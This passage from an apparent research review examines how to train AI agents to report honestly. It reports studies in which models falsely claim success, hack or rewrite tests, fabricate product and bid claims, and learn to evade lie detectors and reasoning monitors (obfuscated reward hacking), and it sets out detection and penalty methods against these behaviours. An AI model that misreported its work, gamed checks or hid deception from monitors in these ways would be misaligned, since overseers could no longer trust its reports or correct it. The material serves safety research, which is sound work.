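The researchers tested this simple rule on logic puzzles, Python functions and school mathematics, in seven combinations of task and model. They counted a run as collapsed if the model answered honestly on at most 20% of the items where it could bluff. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, but most runs well below 1 did. A classifier that the researchers had fitted to one puzzle model's internal activity before training could still separate true cases from false ones after a collapse, so the model had retained the distinction but stopped reporting it.

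Some runs slightly below 1 recovered, because training also made the honest attempts more successful. To isolate this effect, the researchers compared the real check with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the real check's initial average rate. They compared nine pairs of runs below the threshold. With the real check, five runs stayed honest or recovered and two ended in between. With the lottery, all nine collapsed. Rewarding honest attempts therefore worked better when the reward depended on evidence that the model could learn to produce.

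Setting the reward for finding bugs too high also did harm. At a ratio of 2, the two code models recognised correct programs about as often after training as before. At a ratio of 3, they learned to report bugs that weren't there, and called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74%. Each figure comes from a single run, but both models changed in the same way.

This suggests starting with a large reward for honesty and reducing it once the model is good enough to earn it. On the harder logic puzzles, the researchers first trained a model with no reward for bluffing, then switched to a ratio that would have been too low for the original model. The model remained at least 67% honest in all three runs. When they used that ratio from the start, honesty fell to 4–15% and recovered to no more than 47%.

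*TIAR* (2026) varies the reward for declining to answer by question instead of by stage of training. The reward is 1 if all the model's attempts at a question fail, 0 if half succeed, and −1 if all succeed. A repair agent would then be rewarded for admitting failure on a repair beyond its abilities and penalised for doing so on one that it normally completes. This would make it harder to collect h by giving up on easy work.

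### Re-grading a run before calling its report false

The Trust Layer of Sediqin and colleagues audits finished benchmark runs. It never changes a run's score, and the researchers didn't use it for training, but it shows in detail how the checking step can work.

The audit first reruns the benchmark's grading code on the agent's saved output. A program then searches the agent's final message for a claim of success. If the agent claimed success and the regrading confirms that the run failed, the audit records a false claim. If the grading code can't be rerun, the claim stays undecided. A judge model, GPT-5.5, then reviews each false claim and determines by a majority of three votes whether a concrete defect lies behind it.

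Re-grading matters because the original scores were sometimes wrong. For each of the five models in the main study, between two and nine recorded passes turned out to be failures, and one or two recorded failures turned out to be passes. A training reward based on the original scores would have penalised an agent for truthfully claiming success on a task wrongly recorded as a failure. Repeating the re-grading five times on the same output gave the same verdict on every task.

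The researchers applied the audit to 108 professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark and could re-grade 97 of them. The table shows the false claims the audit confirmed. The last column mostly contains agents that said all checks had passed although their own numbers fell short.

| Model | Confirmed false claims in 97 tasks | With a concrete defect | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55 | 26 | 29 |
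| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 35 | 31 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27 | 26 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 | 15 | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made more than three times as many false claims as Claude Opus 5. Sonnet 4.6 had more failures to misreport, but that explains little of the difference, since it fell short of a full pass on 82 tasks and Opus 5 on 73.

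The parts of the audit that rely on interpretation were fairly reliable. Two people who read 50 final messages from Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 48 of them about whether the agent had claimed success, and the program's verdicts closely matched theirs. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, the researchers checked every confirmed false claim by hand and upheld every verdict. These results are good evidence that the audit rarely accuses an agent wrongly, but weaker evidence about how often it misses false claims, which also matters for the deterrence condition.

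A developer could turn the audit into a training reward by penalising false claims, more heavily when they hide a defect, and giving undecided claims neither a penalty nor a reward for success. The drawback is that a false claim would go unpunished on any of the eleven tasks that the researchers couldn't re-grade.

### Rewarding a separate confession

In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a system message prompts the model to write a second account, called a confession, after it has answered. The model lists the instructions it had to follow, reports whether it met each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. If the model admits that it cheated on a test, the admission raises its confession score and doesn't lower the score for its answer.

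Keeping the two rewards apart makes the condition for deterrence much easier to meet. Suppose an accepted confession earns a reward of C, and the judge rejects false confessions at rate q and true ones at rate f. A false confession then earns (1 − q)C on average, and a true one earns (1 − f)C. The true confession earns more whenever q is greater than f, even without a penalty and no matter how much the model gained from bluffing in its answer.

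OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. In one example, the model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" although the counts were wrong, then admitted in the confession that it had not met the requirement. Averaged over the tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. Those cases include ones in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations that went unconfessed was higher.

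In one experiment, OpenAI trained a model's answers and confessions on scores from a weaker judge model. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. Its confessions, however, became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a coherent false one. This is plausible for the tasks OpenAI used, but it is an assumption, and lying might be easier for a more capable model.

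Confessions reveal false claims but don't prevent them. The repair agent could still write that both tests pass, collect the reward for a convincing answer, and admit in the confession that it never ran them. An engineer who read only the answer would be misled. A reward for honesty also can't fix an error that the model doesn't know about. OpenAI says that most missed confessions came from a model that was confused about the instructions or hadn't noticed its mistake. It calls the work a proof of concept, trained at small scale.

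### Penalties for agents that are not being trained

The penalties described so far work by changing a model's weights. An agent with frozen weights can respond to a penalty only if it detects the loss and connects it with what it did. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, using a simulated marketplace where language models wrote product listings and competed for sales. They measured fabrication as the share of a seller's added claims that the product's full record didn't support. Telling the models to be honest did little, and fabrication rates under competitive pressure stayed between 63% and 80%.

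The simulated platform couldn't check the claims. It saw only complaints, which misled buyers didn't always make and satisfied buyers sometimes made by mistake. The researchers designed a penalty that lowers a seller's reputation, shown to the seller as a star rating, and with it the seller's sales. It is proportional to

(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the rate of complaints, r is the seller's reputation, and τ is a threshold a little above the rate that honest sellers receive.

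The formula's threshold addresses one problem in the deterrence calculation, false positives. Honest sellers kept all their sales under the full formula, but only 89% when the researchers removed the threshold and 91% under a constant penalty rate. The platform can subtract a baseline because it sees many sales from each seller, whereas a grader with one report has no baseline. The factor 1 + λr addresses another, falling detection. The simulation assumes buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so the penalty rises with reputation, to about 4.6 times its base level.

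A seller could deliberately keep its fabrications just under the threshold, but the researchers estimate that this would mislead only about 2% of buyers. When they instructed models to try it, the models exceeded the threshold and lost reputation.

The penalty made buyers less likely to meet a dishonest seller, because such sellers lost sales. By itself, though, it barely changed what the sellers wrote. Sellers with and without the penalty, both given a generic prompt to reflect at the same moments, showed almost no difference in fabrication. The researchers then replaced the generic prompt with a short note that appeared only after a seller's score had fallen. The note told the seller to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have reduced them. It didn't mention honesty or identify which claim to remove.

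Combining the penalty with a lesson kept in the agent's memory cut fabrication by 57 percentage points in Gemma-3-27B and 62 in Llama-3.3-70B, the two open models, which had fabricated most. The reductions in the two commercial models were 17 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 34 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Without memory, the sellers became honest while their scores were falling and started fabricating again when their reputations recovered.

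Explaining the rule in advance was much less effective than the note. When Yang, Wang and colleagues told sellers in every round that fabrication would reduce their reputation and sales, many sellers gave reasons for correcting themselves, but fabrication stayed near 50%. With the note, it fell to between 6% and 31%. Su similarly found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on verified task success across 240 runs.

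The evidence comes from only four models in a simulation, and product listings are very different from repair reports. But the result matters for an agent that edits its harness while its weights stay frozen, because its model can't learn from a lower score alone. A harness that records the loss in memory and prompts the model to look for the cause would be closer to the setup that worked in the marketplace.

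## Do such penalties produce honesty or concealment?

A penalty for detected lies can make an agent honest, but it can also teach the agent to lie in ways the detector misses. Experiments have produced both outcomes, sometimes from the same model and data. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught nearly all lies, or when training kept the model close to an honest starting point.

### Two ways for detected lies to become rare

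Suppose the repair agent falsely claims success in 60% of its reports, and a detector catches 80% of those claims. The detector then correctly flags 48% of all reports. After training with a penalty, it flags only 6%. The agent might now lie in 7.5% of its reports, with the detector still catching 80% of the lies, so that 1.5% of reports contain an undetected lie. Or it might lie as often as before, with the detector catching only 10% of the lies, so that 54% of reports contain an undetected lie.

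The reward rises whether the agent becomes more honest or better at concealing deception, so a developer can't tell from the reward which has happened. Finding out requires a held-out evaluation, such as running hidden tests on a random sample of repairs and comparing the results with the agent's reports.

Training can make lies harder to detect even if the agent never plans to evade anything. Suppose the agent attempts an impossible repair eight times. An honest report earns 1, a lie that the detector catches earns −1, and a lie that it misses earns 2. If the agent gives four honest reports, three caught lies and one missed lie, the average reward is 0.375. GRPO reinforces attempts that score above their group's average, so it reinforces the missed lie, at 1.625 above average, more than each honest report, at 0.625 above.

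What the model learns from this depends on why the detector missed the lie. If the miss was random, that lie was no different from the three that were caught. Lies in this group earn −0.25 on average, so lying becomes rarer over many such groups. If the detector reliably misses one kind of lie, training makes that kind more common and the detection rate falls. Training can then produce concealment even where the deterrence condition predicts honesty.

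Penalties on a model's written reasoning are especially likely to produce concealment. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI earlier that year. A monitor read the reasoning a model wrote before answering, and training penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to hack the reward. The reasoning then stopped triggering the monitor, a result known as obfuscated reward hacking.

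A report without false claims is useful in itself, but a penalty that removes mentions of cheating from an agent's reasoning is useful only if the cheating stops too. If the cheating continues, the penalty has destroyed evidence that a person or another monitor could have used. Developers can reduce this risk by hiding the reasoning from whatever sets the reward and using it only for monitoring. Training on the answer may still put some pressure on the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

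### When lie detectors led to honesty

Cundy and Gleave produced both honesty and concealment in a controlled experiment. They built a dataset of about 65,000 simulated conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply to the same question. In one conversation, an app had recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asked whether anything unusual had happened. The truthful reply described the incident and the deceptive one denied it. The researchers called a reply deceptive only if it contradicted facts given earlier in the conversation.

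Their detector was a simple classifier that read a language model's internal activity as the model processed a reply. They trained it on correct labels for 5% of the conversations, then applied it to the rest. This imitates a company with a few careful, expensive reviewers and many cheap ones who prefer a pleasant lie to the truth unless the detector flags it. A truthful reply was worth 1, a caught lie −1 and a missed lie 2. Simulated reviewers chose at random between a truthful reply and a lie, with odds set by these values, so they preferred a missed lie to the truth about 73% of the time and a caught lie about 12% of the time.

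The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on these choices by two methods. With GRPO, the model wrote its own replies, and a reward model fitted to the reviewers' choices scored them. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learned only from the fixed pairs of replies in the dataset. GPT-4o then classified the trained model's replies to new questions. Its labels matched human labels 91% of the time.

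With GRPO, lying rose abruptly when the detection rate fell below roughly 70–75%. The trained model lied in 8% of its replies when the detector caught 95% of the lies in the dataset, but in 93% when the detector caught 57%. Models trained below the 70–75% range nearly always evaded the detector they had trained against. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the detector got worse, but stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

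Based on average rewards alone, the threshold should be much lower. At a fixed detection rate q, a lie earns 2 − 3q on average, which is less than the 1 earned by telling the truth when q is above a third. The models trained with GRPO still became deceptive at a detection rate about twice that high. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to GRPO letting a model try many replies and learn which ones score well. The lies it settles on can then be much harder to detect than those in the dataset. A model trained with DPO gets no scores for its own lies.

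The KL anchor, which keeps a trained model close to its original behaviour, also affected how often models lied. At a detection rate of about 70%, strengthening the anchor brought lying towards zero, while a weak anchor led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies. At a detection rate of about 90%, the anchor's strength made much less difference. An anchor preserves honesty only if the starting model is honest, and these models had already been through training that encourages honesty.

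The good results at high detection rates may not be robust. The researchers suspect that missed lies were too rare in the data for the reward model to learn what they had in common. A more capable reward model might learn this from fewer examples. When they used a stronger reward model with GRPO, training generally produced more lying at the same detection rate.

Concealment was also incomplete. Many lies from the model trained against the 57% detector scored below the warning threshold but well above truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but produced more false positives. This is one reason to keep a detector's full scores and not only its verdicts.

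The detector always read the original model's internal activity, even when it scored text from the trained model, so training could defeat it only by changing what the model wrote. If a detector reads the model being trained, training can also defeat it by changing the internal activity it relies on.

Cundy and Gleave recommend detection rates above 90%, training methods with little exploration (such as DPO), a strong anchor to an honest model, and a separate monitor that plays no part in the labelling. They used only one dataset, and its conversations gave the model no task to complete. A repair agent must also learn to make repairs, and it may learn this less well from methods with little exploration.

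*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested much larger models. It found that with a detection rate of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. The trend is encouraging, because larger models could have been better at finding the detector's gaps. But 14% is high for such an accurate detector. The results were also sensitive to distribution shift, a difference between the data a detector learned from and the data it later checks. A repair agent that moves to a new kind of project would create such a shift.

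### Penalising a hack or discarding it

Developers can also use a detector to discard suspicious attempts, so that the model learns nothing from them. *Steering RL Training* (ariaw, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compared this with a penalty. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a flaw that let it replace the tests. Replacing tests is tampering rather than false reporting, but both raise the same problem of the model evading a detector.

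Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack the tests in 0.09% of its answers. Without a safeguard, the model learned to hack them within about 100 training steps in every run, and the trained models hacked 79% of the evaluation problems. The penalty subtracted the reward for a correct answer from every flagged attempt. The alternative, called screening, removed flagged attempts before the model was updated.

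With a perfect detector, the penalty kept hacking at about 0%, and discarding flagged attempts kept it at 0.9%. Both models also solved more problems than one trained without the flaw, which surprised the researchers and which they couldn't fully explain. Discarding was slightly less effective because it doesn't discourage the flagged behaviour. It doesn't discourage related behaviour either. The detector didn't flag attempts that replaced the tests but also solved the problem, and these became more common during training.

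The difference was larger with imperfect detectors. Across all detectors, hacking exceeded 20% in four runs with discarding and one with a penalty. But penalties harmed programming ability more when the detector made mistakes. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with discarding performed about 2.3% better, probably because the penalty applies to a whole answer, so penalising a wrongly flagged solution teaches the model to avoid good code.

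The type of error a detector made may have mattered as well as the number. One detector was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It was only 80% accurate during training, yet its penalty prevented hacking in all three runs. Another detector used the correct labels with 10% flipped at random. It was more accurate, but hacking took over in one of its three penalty runs. The researchers suggest that the probe may also have reacted to early signs of hacking. With only three penalty runs per detector, chance could explain much of this difference.

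The size of the penalty helps explain the failed run, because a flagged hack lost only the reward it had gained. If the detector misses one hack in ten, hacking still earns a tenth of the full reward on average, while an honest failure earns nothing from the tests. A model can't learn how to evade a detector from random errors, but those errors can still make hacking more rewarding than honest failure.

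The third detector was a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Its accuracy fell from 67% on saved examples to about 50% during training, although it still caught roughly 85–95% of hacks. Penalising the attempts it flagged gave some protection, but the many false positives reduced programming ability. When the researchers used it to discard attempts instead, two of three runs learned to hack. A high detection rate can therefore protect against hacking even when accuracy is poor, if developers accept weaker performance.

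Some results also suggested concealment. In runs where the model learned to hack, detectors lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy between the start and end of training. In the other runs, accuracy fell slightly or rose. Some models' answers changed in ways that could have made hacks harder to detect, but there were too few runs to establish that evasion caused the drop.

### Penalties based on internal activity

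A detector that reads an agent's internal activity doesn't depend on the agent describing its work honestly. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, built a training penalty from such a detector. They gave small models permission to rewrite the tests for programming problems, then penalised answers when the model's internal activity resembled the pattern associated with taking a shortcut.

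The researchers found this pattern by writing pairs of sentences about matters other than programming, with one sentence describing exploiting a measure and the other describing doing the work properly. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the two gave a direction for "shortcut". They used the same method to find directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated. Only the shortcut direction closely followed the rise of hacking during training. A detector aimed at deception might therefore miss hacks that the model represents mainly as shortcuts.

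Wu and Tang reduce an answer's reward before GRPO converts it into an advantage, the answer's score relative to its group, so that the conversion doesn't undo the penalty. They first compute z, which measures how far an answer's shortcut score is above or below the average for its group. An answer with z above 0 has its reward r changed to

r′ = r × (1 − α × σ(z)).

Here α sets the strength of the penalty, and σ(z) rises from 0.5 towards 1 as z increases. Answers with average or lower scores keep their full reward. They get no bonus, because rewarding unusually low scores could teach the model to suppress the signal.

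In their setup, a successful hack or a correct solution earned 3.5 before any penalty, while code that ran but failed the tests earned 0.5. For a hack with z = 1, σ(z) is 0.73, so the hack earns 0.94 with α = 1, still more than an honest failure, and −1.62 with α = 2. This fits the results for Phi-4-mini, one of the two main models, whose hacking rate was 84.0% with α = 1 and 24.9% with α = 2.

The table compares this penalty with other methods. The percentage of problems solved comes from a separate evaluation in which the models couldn't rewrite the tests.

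| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacked | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacked | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could rewrite tests, no safeguard | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction blocked while writing answers | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Penalty from shortcut score, with α = 2 | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
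| Could not rewrite tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The reduction in this kind of hacking is clear because the researchers measured what the models did to the tests, not the shortcut score. The penalty also worked better than the judge model, though Wu and Tang deliberately gave the judge only general instructions. The last row shows that removing access to the tests worked better than any penalty. Wu and Tang accept this, but they allowed access so that there would be hacking to study.

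The experiments did not test for concealment. Only models trained without the penalty were checked for changes in the shortcut direction, and it was almost unchanged, but those models had no incentive to hide the signal. A direct test would examine the 15–25% of answers that were still hacks after training with the penalty. If their shortcut scores had fallen to the level of honest answers, the models would have learned some concealment along with restraint.

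Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used internal activity without training the agent. They worked with Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks whose tests were deliberately wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating. One method, called activation capping, measures how strongly the model's internal activity points in a direction linked to hacking and removes any excess above a threshold.

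The model originally hacked 27% of the impossible tasks. Capping cut the rate to 3% or less without a significant loss of ability on normal versions of the tasks. Adding a fixed correction at every step of the model's reasoning cut it to 0%. Giving the model written principles against reward hacking cut it to 2%, although the researchers expect such instructions to weaken over long tasks.

The model's weights never changed, so it could not learn to evade the correction. This may matter, because when Wu and Tang blocked the shortcut direction while their models were writing answers during training, the models still learned to hack at high rates. The two studies differ in models and tasks, but a correction that works on a finished model may fail if the model can learn to evade it during training. Meek and colleagues did not test models trained to evade probes, which they leave to future work.

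### Wider misbehaviour and the wording of instructions

According to Wu and Tang, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to hack rewards could become misaligned more broadly. A developer who only conceals hacking from a detector would not remove this risk.

*Steering RL Training* reports that Anthropic found two remedies that limited the spread in a large model. One was a penalty based on an accurate detector, and the other was changing the training instructions to present reward hacking as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The idea is that a model rewarded for breaking an instruction may learn to disregard instructions in general. If the instruction permits the hack, the model doesn't learn this from the same reward.

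Unlike a penalty, inoculation prompting doesn't reward the model for evading a detector, but it may not stop the hacking itself. *Steering RL Training* found that when the permissive instructions were removed after training, some of its small models rarely hacked and others hacked almost all the time. The wording that protected best also reduced programming performance the most. The paper didn't measure broader misbehaviour, and Anthropic didn't measure whether its model still hacked without the special instructions, so the two sets of results are compatible.

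### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also become more deceptive without any change to its weights. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language models competed for contracts in 50 simulated scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real skills, costs and deadlines, and the client saw only what the bidders wrote. After a session, a bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions, which is a simple form of harness editing.

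The bidders were already very deceptive before any rewrite, and one rewrite made them more so. In single-round bids with prompts that didn't mention deception, the six models made false claims in 84–94% of sessions. After the rewrite, they did so in 90–98%. The share of each bidder's turns that contained a false claim rose more clearly, from 36–64% to 48–78%, depending on the model. The bidders also went from winning 2–10% of contracts to winning 20–48%.

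The researchers also guided some rewrites towards honesty and others towards deception, then tried the resulting strategies in nine new scenarios. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-Max won every new contract when guided towards deception, while Qwen3-Max won 67% when guided towards honesty. The researchers conclude that deceptive strategies transfer better, perhaps because exaggeration works anywhere while an honest pitch must fit the bidder's actual strengths.

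This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the bidders guided towards honesty still made false claims in about 40% of turns. Two of the models made more separate false claims per session than they did without guidance. The study therefore compares different degrees and styles of deception. It also tested only one rewrite at a time, so it can't show where many rounds would lead.

Ying and colleagues didn't test a penalty, and the client could not check bids. Because the detection rate was zero and only winning was rewarded, the deterrence condition predicts heavier deception. The experiment shows the pressure that a penalty would have to overcome in an agent that revises its own instructions. If honest strategies do transfer poorly, developers would also need to recheck honesty on each new kind of task.

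Bidders asked to identify their own deception recognised all of it after neutral or honest guidance. After guidance towards deception, Gemini recognised only 67% and Qwen 70%. A rewrite that encourages deception could therefore also weaken checks that rely on the agent to confess.

### Is a detector just another imperfect reward?

If developers subtract a penalty when a detector finds a lie, the new reward is wrong wherever the detector is wrong. A sceptic can therefore say that the penalty only moves the problem to the detector. The agent remains honest until it finds a lie that increases its reward, and a more capable agent on longer tasks can search more widely for one. The agent also gets feedback from every attempt, whereas the detector depends on a limited supply of trusted labels.

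Cundy and Gleave's experiment gives this objection some support. Its reward scheme always gave the highest reward to a lie that the detector missed. When the detector was good, models became honest because training didn't find or reinforce enough of those lies. Training that found and reinforced more of them could produce dishonest models even with the same detector.

The case for penalties is that an imperfect reward can still produce a useful agent if training ends before the agent finds an important gap. Penalties based on imperfect detectors achieved this in several experiments and preserved much of the models' ability. But the evidence comes mostly from small models. The training runs in *Steering RL Training* and in Wu and Tang's study lasted only 200 steps, and both studies looked for a kind of hack the researchers already knew about. These two studies offer little assurance that penalties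 would work on a frontier model that trains for much longer and can find new hacks.

Adding a second detector helps only if it catches lies that the first one misses. If two detectors each miss 20% of lies, only 4% get past both when their misses are independent, but 20% do when they miss the same lies. Two judge models that read the same report may share many weaknesses. A judge that reads the report and a program that reruns the hidden tests should share fewer, because the wording of the report can't change the test results. But training against both detectors will favour any lies that both miss, so the share that gets past both may rise above 4%.

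Developers can also make honest behaviour easier to reward. In Wu and Tang's experiment, the models first tried to rewrite the tests but failed to make their programs pass. They then tried to solve the problems properly, earned little reward, and went back to rewriting the tests, this time with more success. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and did return to it. When the researchers limited how many correct answers the models could learn from, hacking returned sooner.

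This suggests that tasks the agent can't complete will give it the strongest incentive to get around a penalty. If the repair agent needs a missing file, developers could let it report the problem and earn credit only once a program confirms that the file is absent. The agent would then have an honest way to earn reward, and the developers would learn that the task was broken.

Whatever penalty they use, developers need a check that they don't use to train the agent or to choose which version to keep. Selection can produce concealment even when the weights are frozen. If a developer generates 80 versions of a harness and keeps the one with the fewest flagged lies, that version may be the most honest, or it may be the one whose lies the detector misses most often. Hidden tests on a sample of its repairs can distinguish the two, but if the developer then uses the results to choose later versions,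 selection can also favour versions that evade the hidden tests.

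## How does an adversarial critic catch a false success?

An adversarial critic receives the agent's work and the agent's claim about it, and names one specific fault. It doesn't have to decide whether the work as a whole is good. An outside check, called the validator, then establishes whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic earns a reward and the agent doesn't. This division of labour helps because a quick test can often confirm a fault that took judgment to find.

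In 2024, OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out bugs in code. OpenAI also trained a "prover" to write solutions that a weaker "verifier" could check, in a setup called a prover–verifier game.

### One input that breaks the repair

Suppose the agent has added its special line for 2024 and reports that the program now handles leap years. The critic reads the code, notices the special line, and proposes February 2028 as an input. The validator runs that input through both the repaired program and a correct reference program that neither model can see. The reference returns 29 and the repaired program returns 28. This confirms the fault, so the critic earns a reward of 1 and the agent earns 0.

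If the critic had proposed February 2023, both programs would have returned 28, and the agent would have earned 1 and the critic 0. The critic would also earn 0 for proposing a thirteenth month, because the reference program has no valid answer to compare with the agent's.

Training on many such rounds changes both models. The agent might learn to return 29 days for February in every year divisible by four. Testing February 2028 then no longer exposes a fault, but testing February 2100 does, because most century years aren't leap years. The critic then earns more reward by proposing century years, until the agent learns the full rule and the critic can find no more faults.

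A critic can disprove an agent's claim of success by finding one input on which the repair fails, but a repair that passes the critic's tests may still be broken. Suppose the critic finds a failing input for 40% of broken repairs. A broken repair then earns 0.6 on average and a sound one earns 1, so training favours sound repairs. But an agent that can't produce a sound repair still earns more by submitting a broken one as a success than by admitting failure for no reward. By the deterrence condition, developers would have to reward an admission with more than 0.6, or penalise a confirmed fault by more than 1.5.

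The validator also protects honest agents by rejecting accusations against sound repairs, even when the critic objects to everything. The overall false-positive rate therefore depends on the validator, not the critic, while the detection rate depends on both.

A failing input can disprove only claims about what the program does, so the validator would still need the protected command log to disprove a claim that both tests ran.

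### Training the agent and the critic together

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, train an agent and a critic against each other in this way. The name stands for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic. The method starts from the fact that an answer is fully correct only if it meets every requirement, so its worst failure settles the matter. If a critic can find that failure, nobody has to check the rest. The objective is

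max over agents, min over critics, of E[R(s, a, c)].

Here s is the task, a is the agent's answer, and c is the requirement that the critic expects the answer to violate. R is 1 if the answer meets that requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average over many tasks. The agent tries to raise this average, and the critic tries to lower it.

Each round of training has five steps:

1. The agent writes several answers to each task.
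2. The critic names possible faults in each answer.
3. The validator checks each one.
4. An update makes the agent more likely to write answers that passed the checks, and less likely to write answers to the same task that failed.
5. A similar update makes the critic more likely to name faults that the validator confirmed, and less likely to name ones it rejected.

Both updates use DPO. Cundy and Gleave applied it to a fixed dataset, but here the models write new answers and criticisms every round, so the preference pairs reflect their current weaknesses.

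Wu and colleagues tested the method on short biographies and on programs. A biography is more like an agent's report because it is a list of claims. The critic picks a sentence from the biography and states the false claim in at most eight words. The validator first confirms that the claim appears in that sentence, because otherwise the critic could earn rewards by inventing errors. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia.

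The table compares the critic with two common alternatives. FactTune-FS checks every fact in every biography, while ArmoRM is a fixed reward model that scores a biography without checking its facts. The results are for eight-sentence biographies that Qwen3-8B wrote about 50 people who weren't in the training data.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Share correct | Checks during training |
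|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Check every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Adversarial critic | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic achieved slightly better accuracy than exhaustive checking with less than a fifth of the checks. It avoids more checks on longer texts, because an eight-sentence biography contains about 30 facts and a four-sentence one about 17. Exhaustive checking also counts some facts several times. From one sentence about the performer Aaron Kwok, it might extract that he is a singer, a Hong Kong singer and a renowned Hong Kong singer, and count all three towards the reward.

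The critic is slightly more accurate than exhaustive checking, and this advantage held up when the researchers repeated the experiment three times with a smaller model. The critic averaged 83.1% and exhaustive checking averaged 79.3%.

The gains were even smaller for programs. Training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with the critic raised its average benchmark score from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training on a fixed set of tests and 55.3 for training on a fixed reward model. Training with the critic used 2,000 problems and 192,000 test runs, while training on the fixed tests used about 22,000 problems and 7.86 million runs. Running a test takes little compute, so the saving in runs matters less than it does for biographies. The critic's main advantage is that it can propose inputs missing from the test suite.

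The validator's weak point is the reference program. The validator needs that program's answer to confirm that February 2028 breaks the repair, but a developer who already has a correct program may not need the agent. Wu and colleagues had a language model write the reference solutions and kept those that passed the dataset's own tests. A reference could still contain a bug that the tests miss, which would lead the validator to reject a correct accusation or confirm a false one. Reference solutions from a different model, GPT-4o, gave almost the same average score, 56.5, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the agent and the reference sharing flaws.

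A critic needs a reliable validator to be useful. With random verdicts in place of the validator's, the accuracy of the smaller model's biographies fell slightly over training, from 61.9% to 60.7%.

Many tasks have no such validator. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) applied RLAC to four tests of social understanding, such as recognising humour or a speaker's intentions, without any correct labels for training. Scores rose by 10.6 points on one test and by about two points on two others, and fell by about one point on humour. The researchers had less reason to tune RLAC carefully because it was a rival to their own method, which did better on all four tests. Even so, the mixed results fit the idea that much of RLAC's strength comes from the validator.

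### Training a detector against a cheat

When nobody can confirm individual faults, developers can train a model to cheat and use its cheating to train a detector. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that learn from a reward model, which imitates human preferences. It calls the cheating model the Hacker and the detector the Auditor.

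The Hacker learns to maximise the average of

R(x, y) + λ log A(x, y) − β D.

R is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. A is the Auditor's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the response is genuinely good. The logarithm of A is close to zero when the Auditor rates a response as probably good and strongly negative when it rates it as a probable exploit, so this term penalises the Hacker for responses the Auditor flags. The last term is the KL anchor, where D measures how far the Hacker has drifted from its original way of writing. This term stops the Hacker from producing gibberish that scores well. The researchers set λ to 0.5 and β to 0.1.

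Suppose the reward model scores an exploit at 0.89 and the Auditor scores it at 0.21. If we leave out the anchor, the Hacker's reward is 0.89 + 0.5 × log 0.21, or about 0.11. If the Auditor also scored the exploit at 0.89, the reward would be about 0.83. The Hacker therefore learns to look for exploits that both models miss.

The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activity. Its examples of genuine work are responses that people preferred, and its examples of cheating come from the Hacker. Because the Hacker sometimes writes a good response, the researchers use only those of its responses that earn more reward than the preferred response and change the internal activity in a different direction from the one that separates preferred responses from rejected ones. This selection raised the Auditor's chance of ranking a genuine response above an exploit to 82%, from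 58% with randomly chosen examples.

In the second stage, the researchers discard the Hacker, freeze the Auditor, and train the actual agent on a gated reward:

gated reward = R × A^γ.

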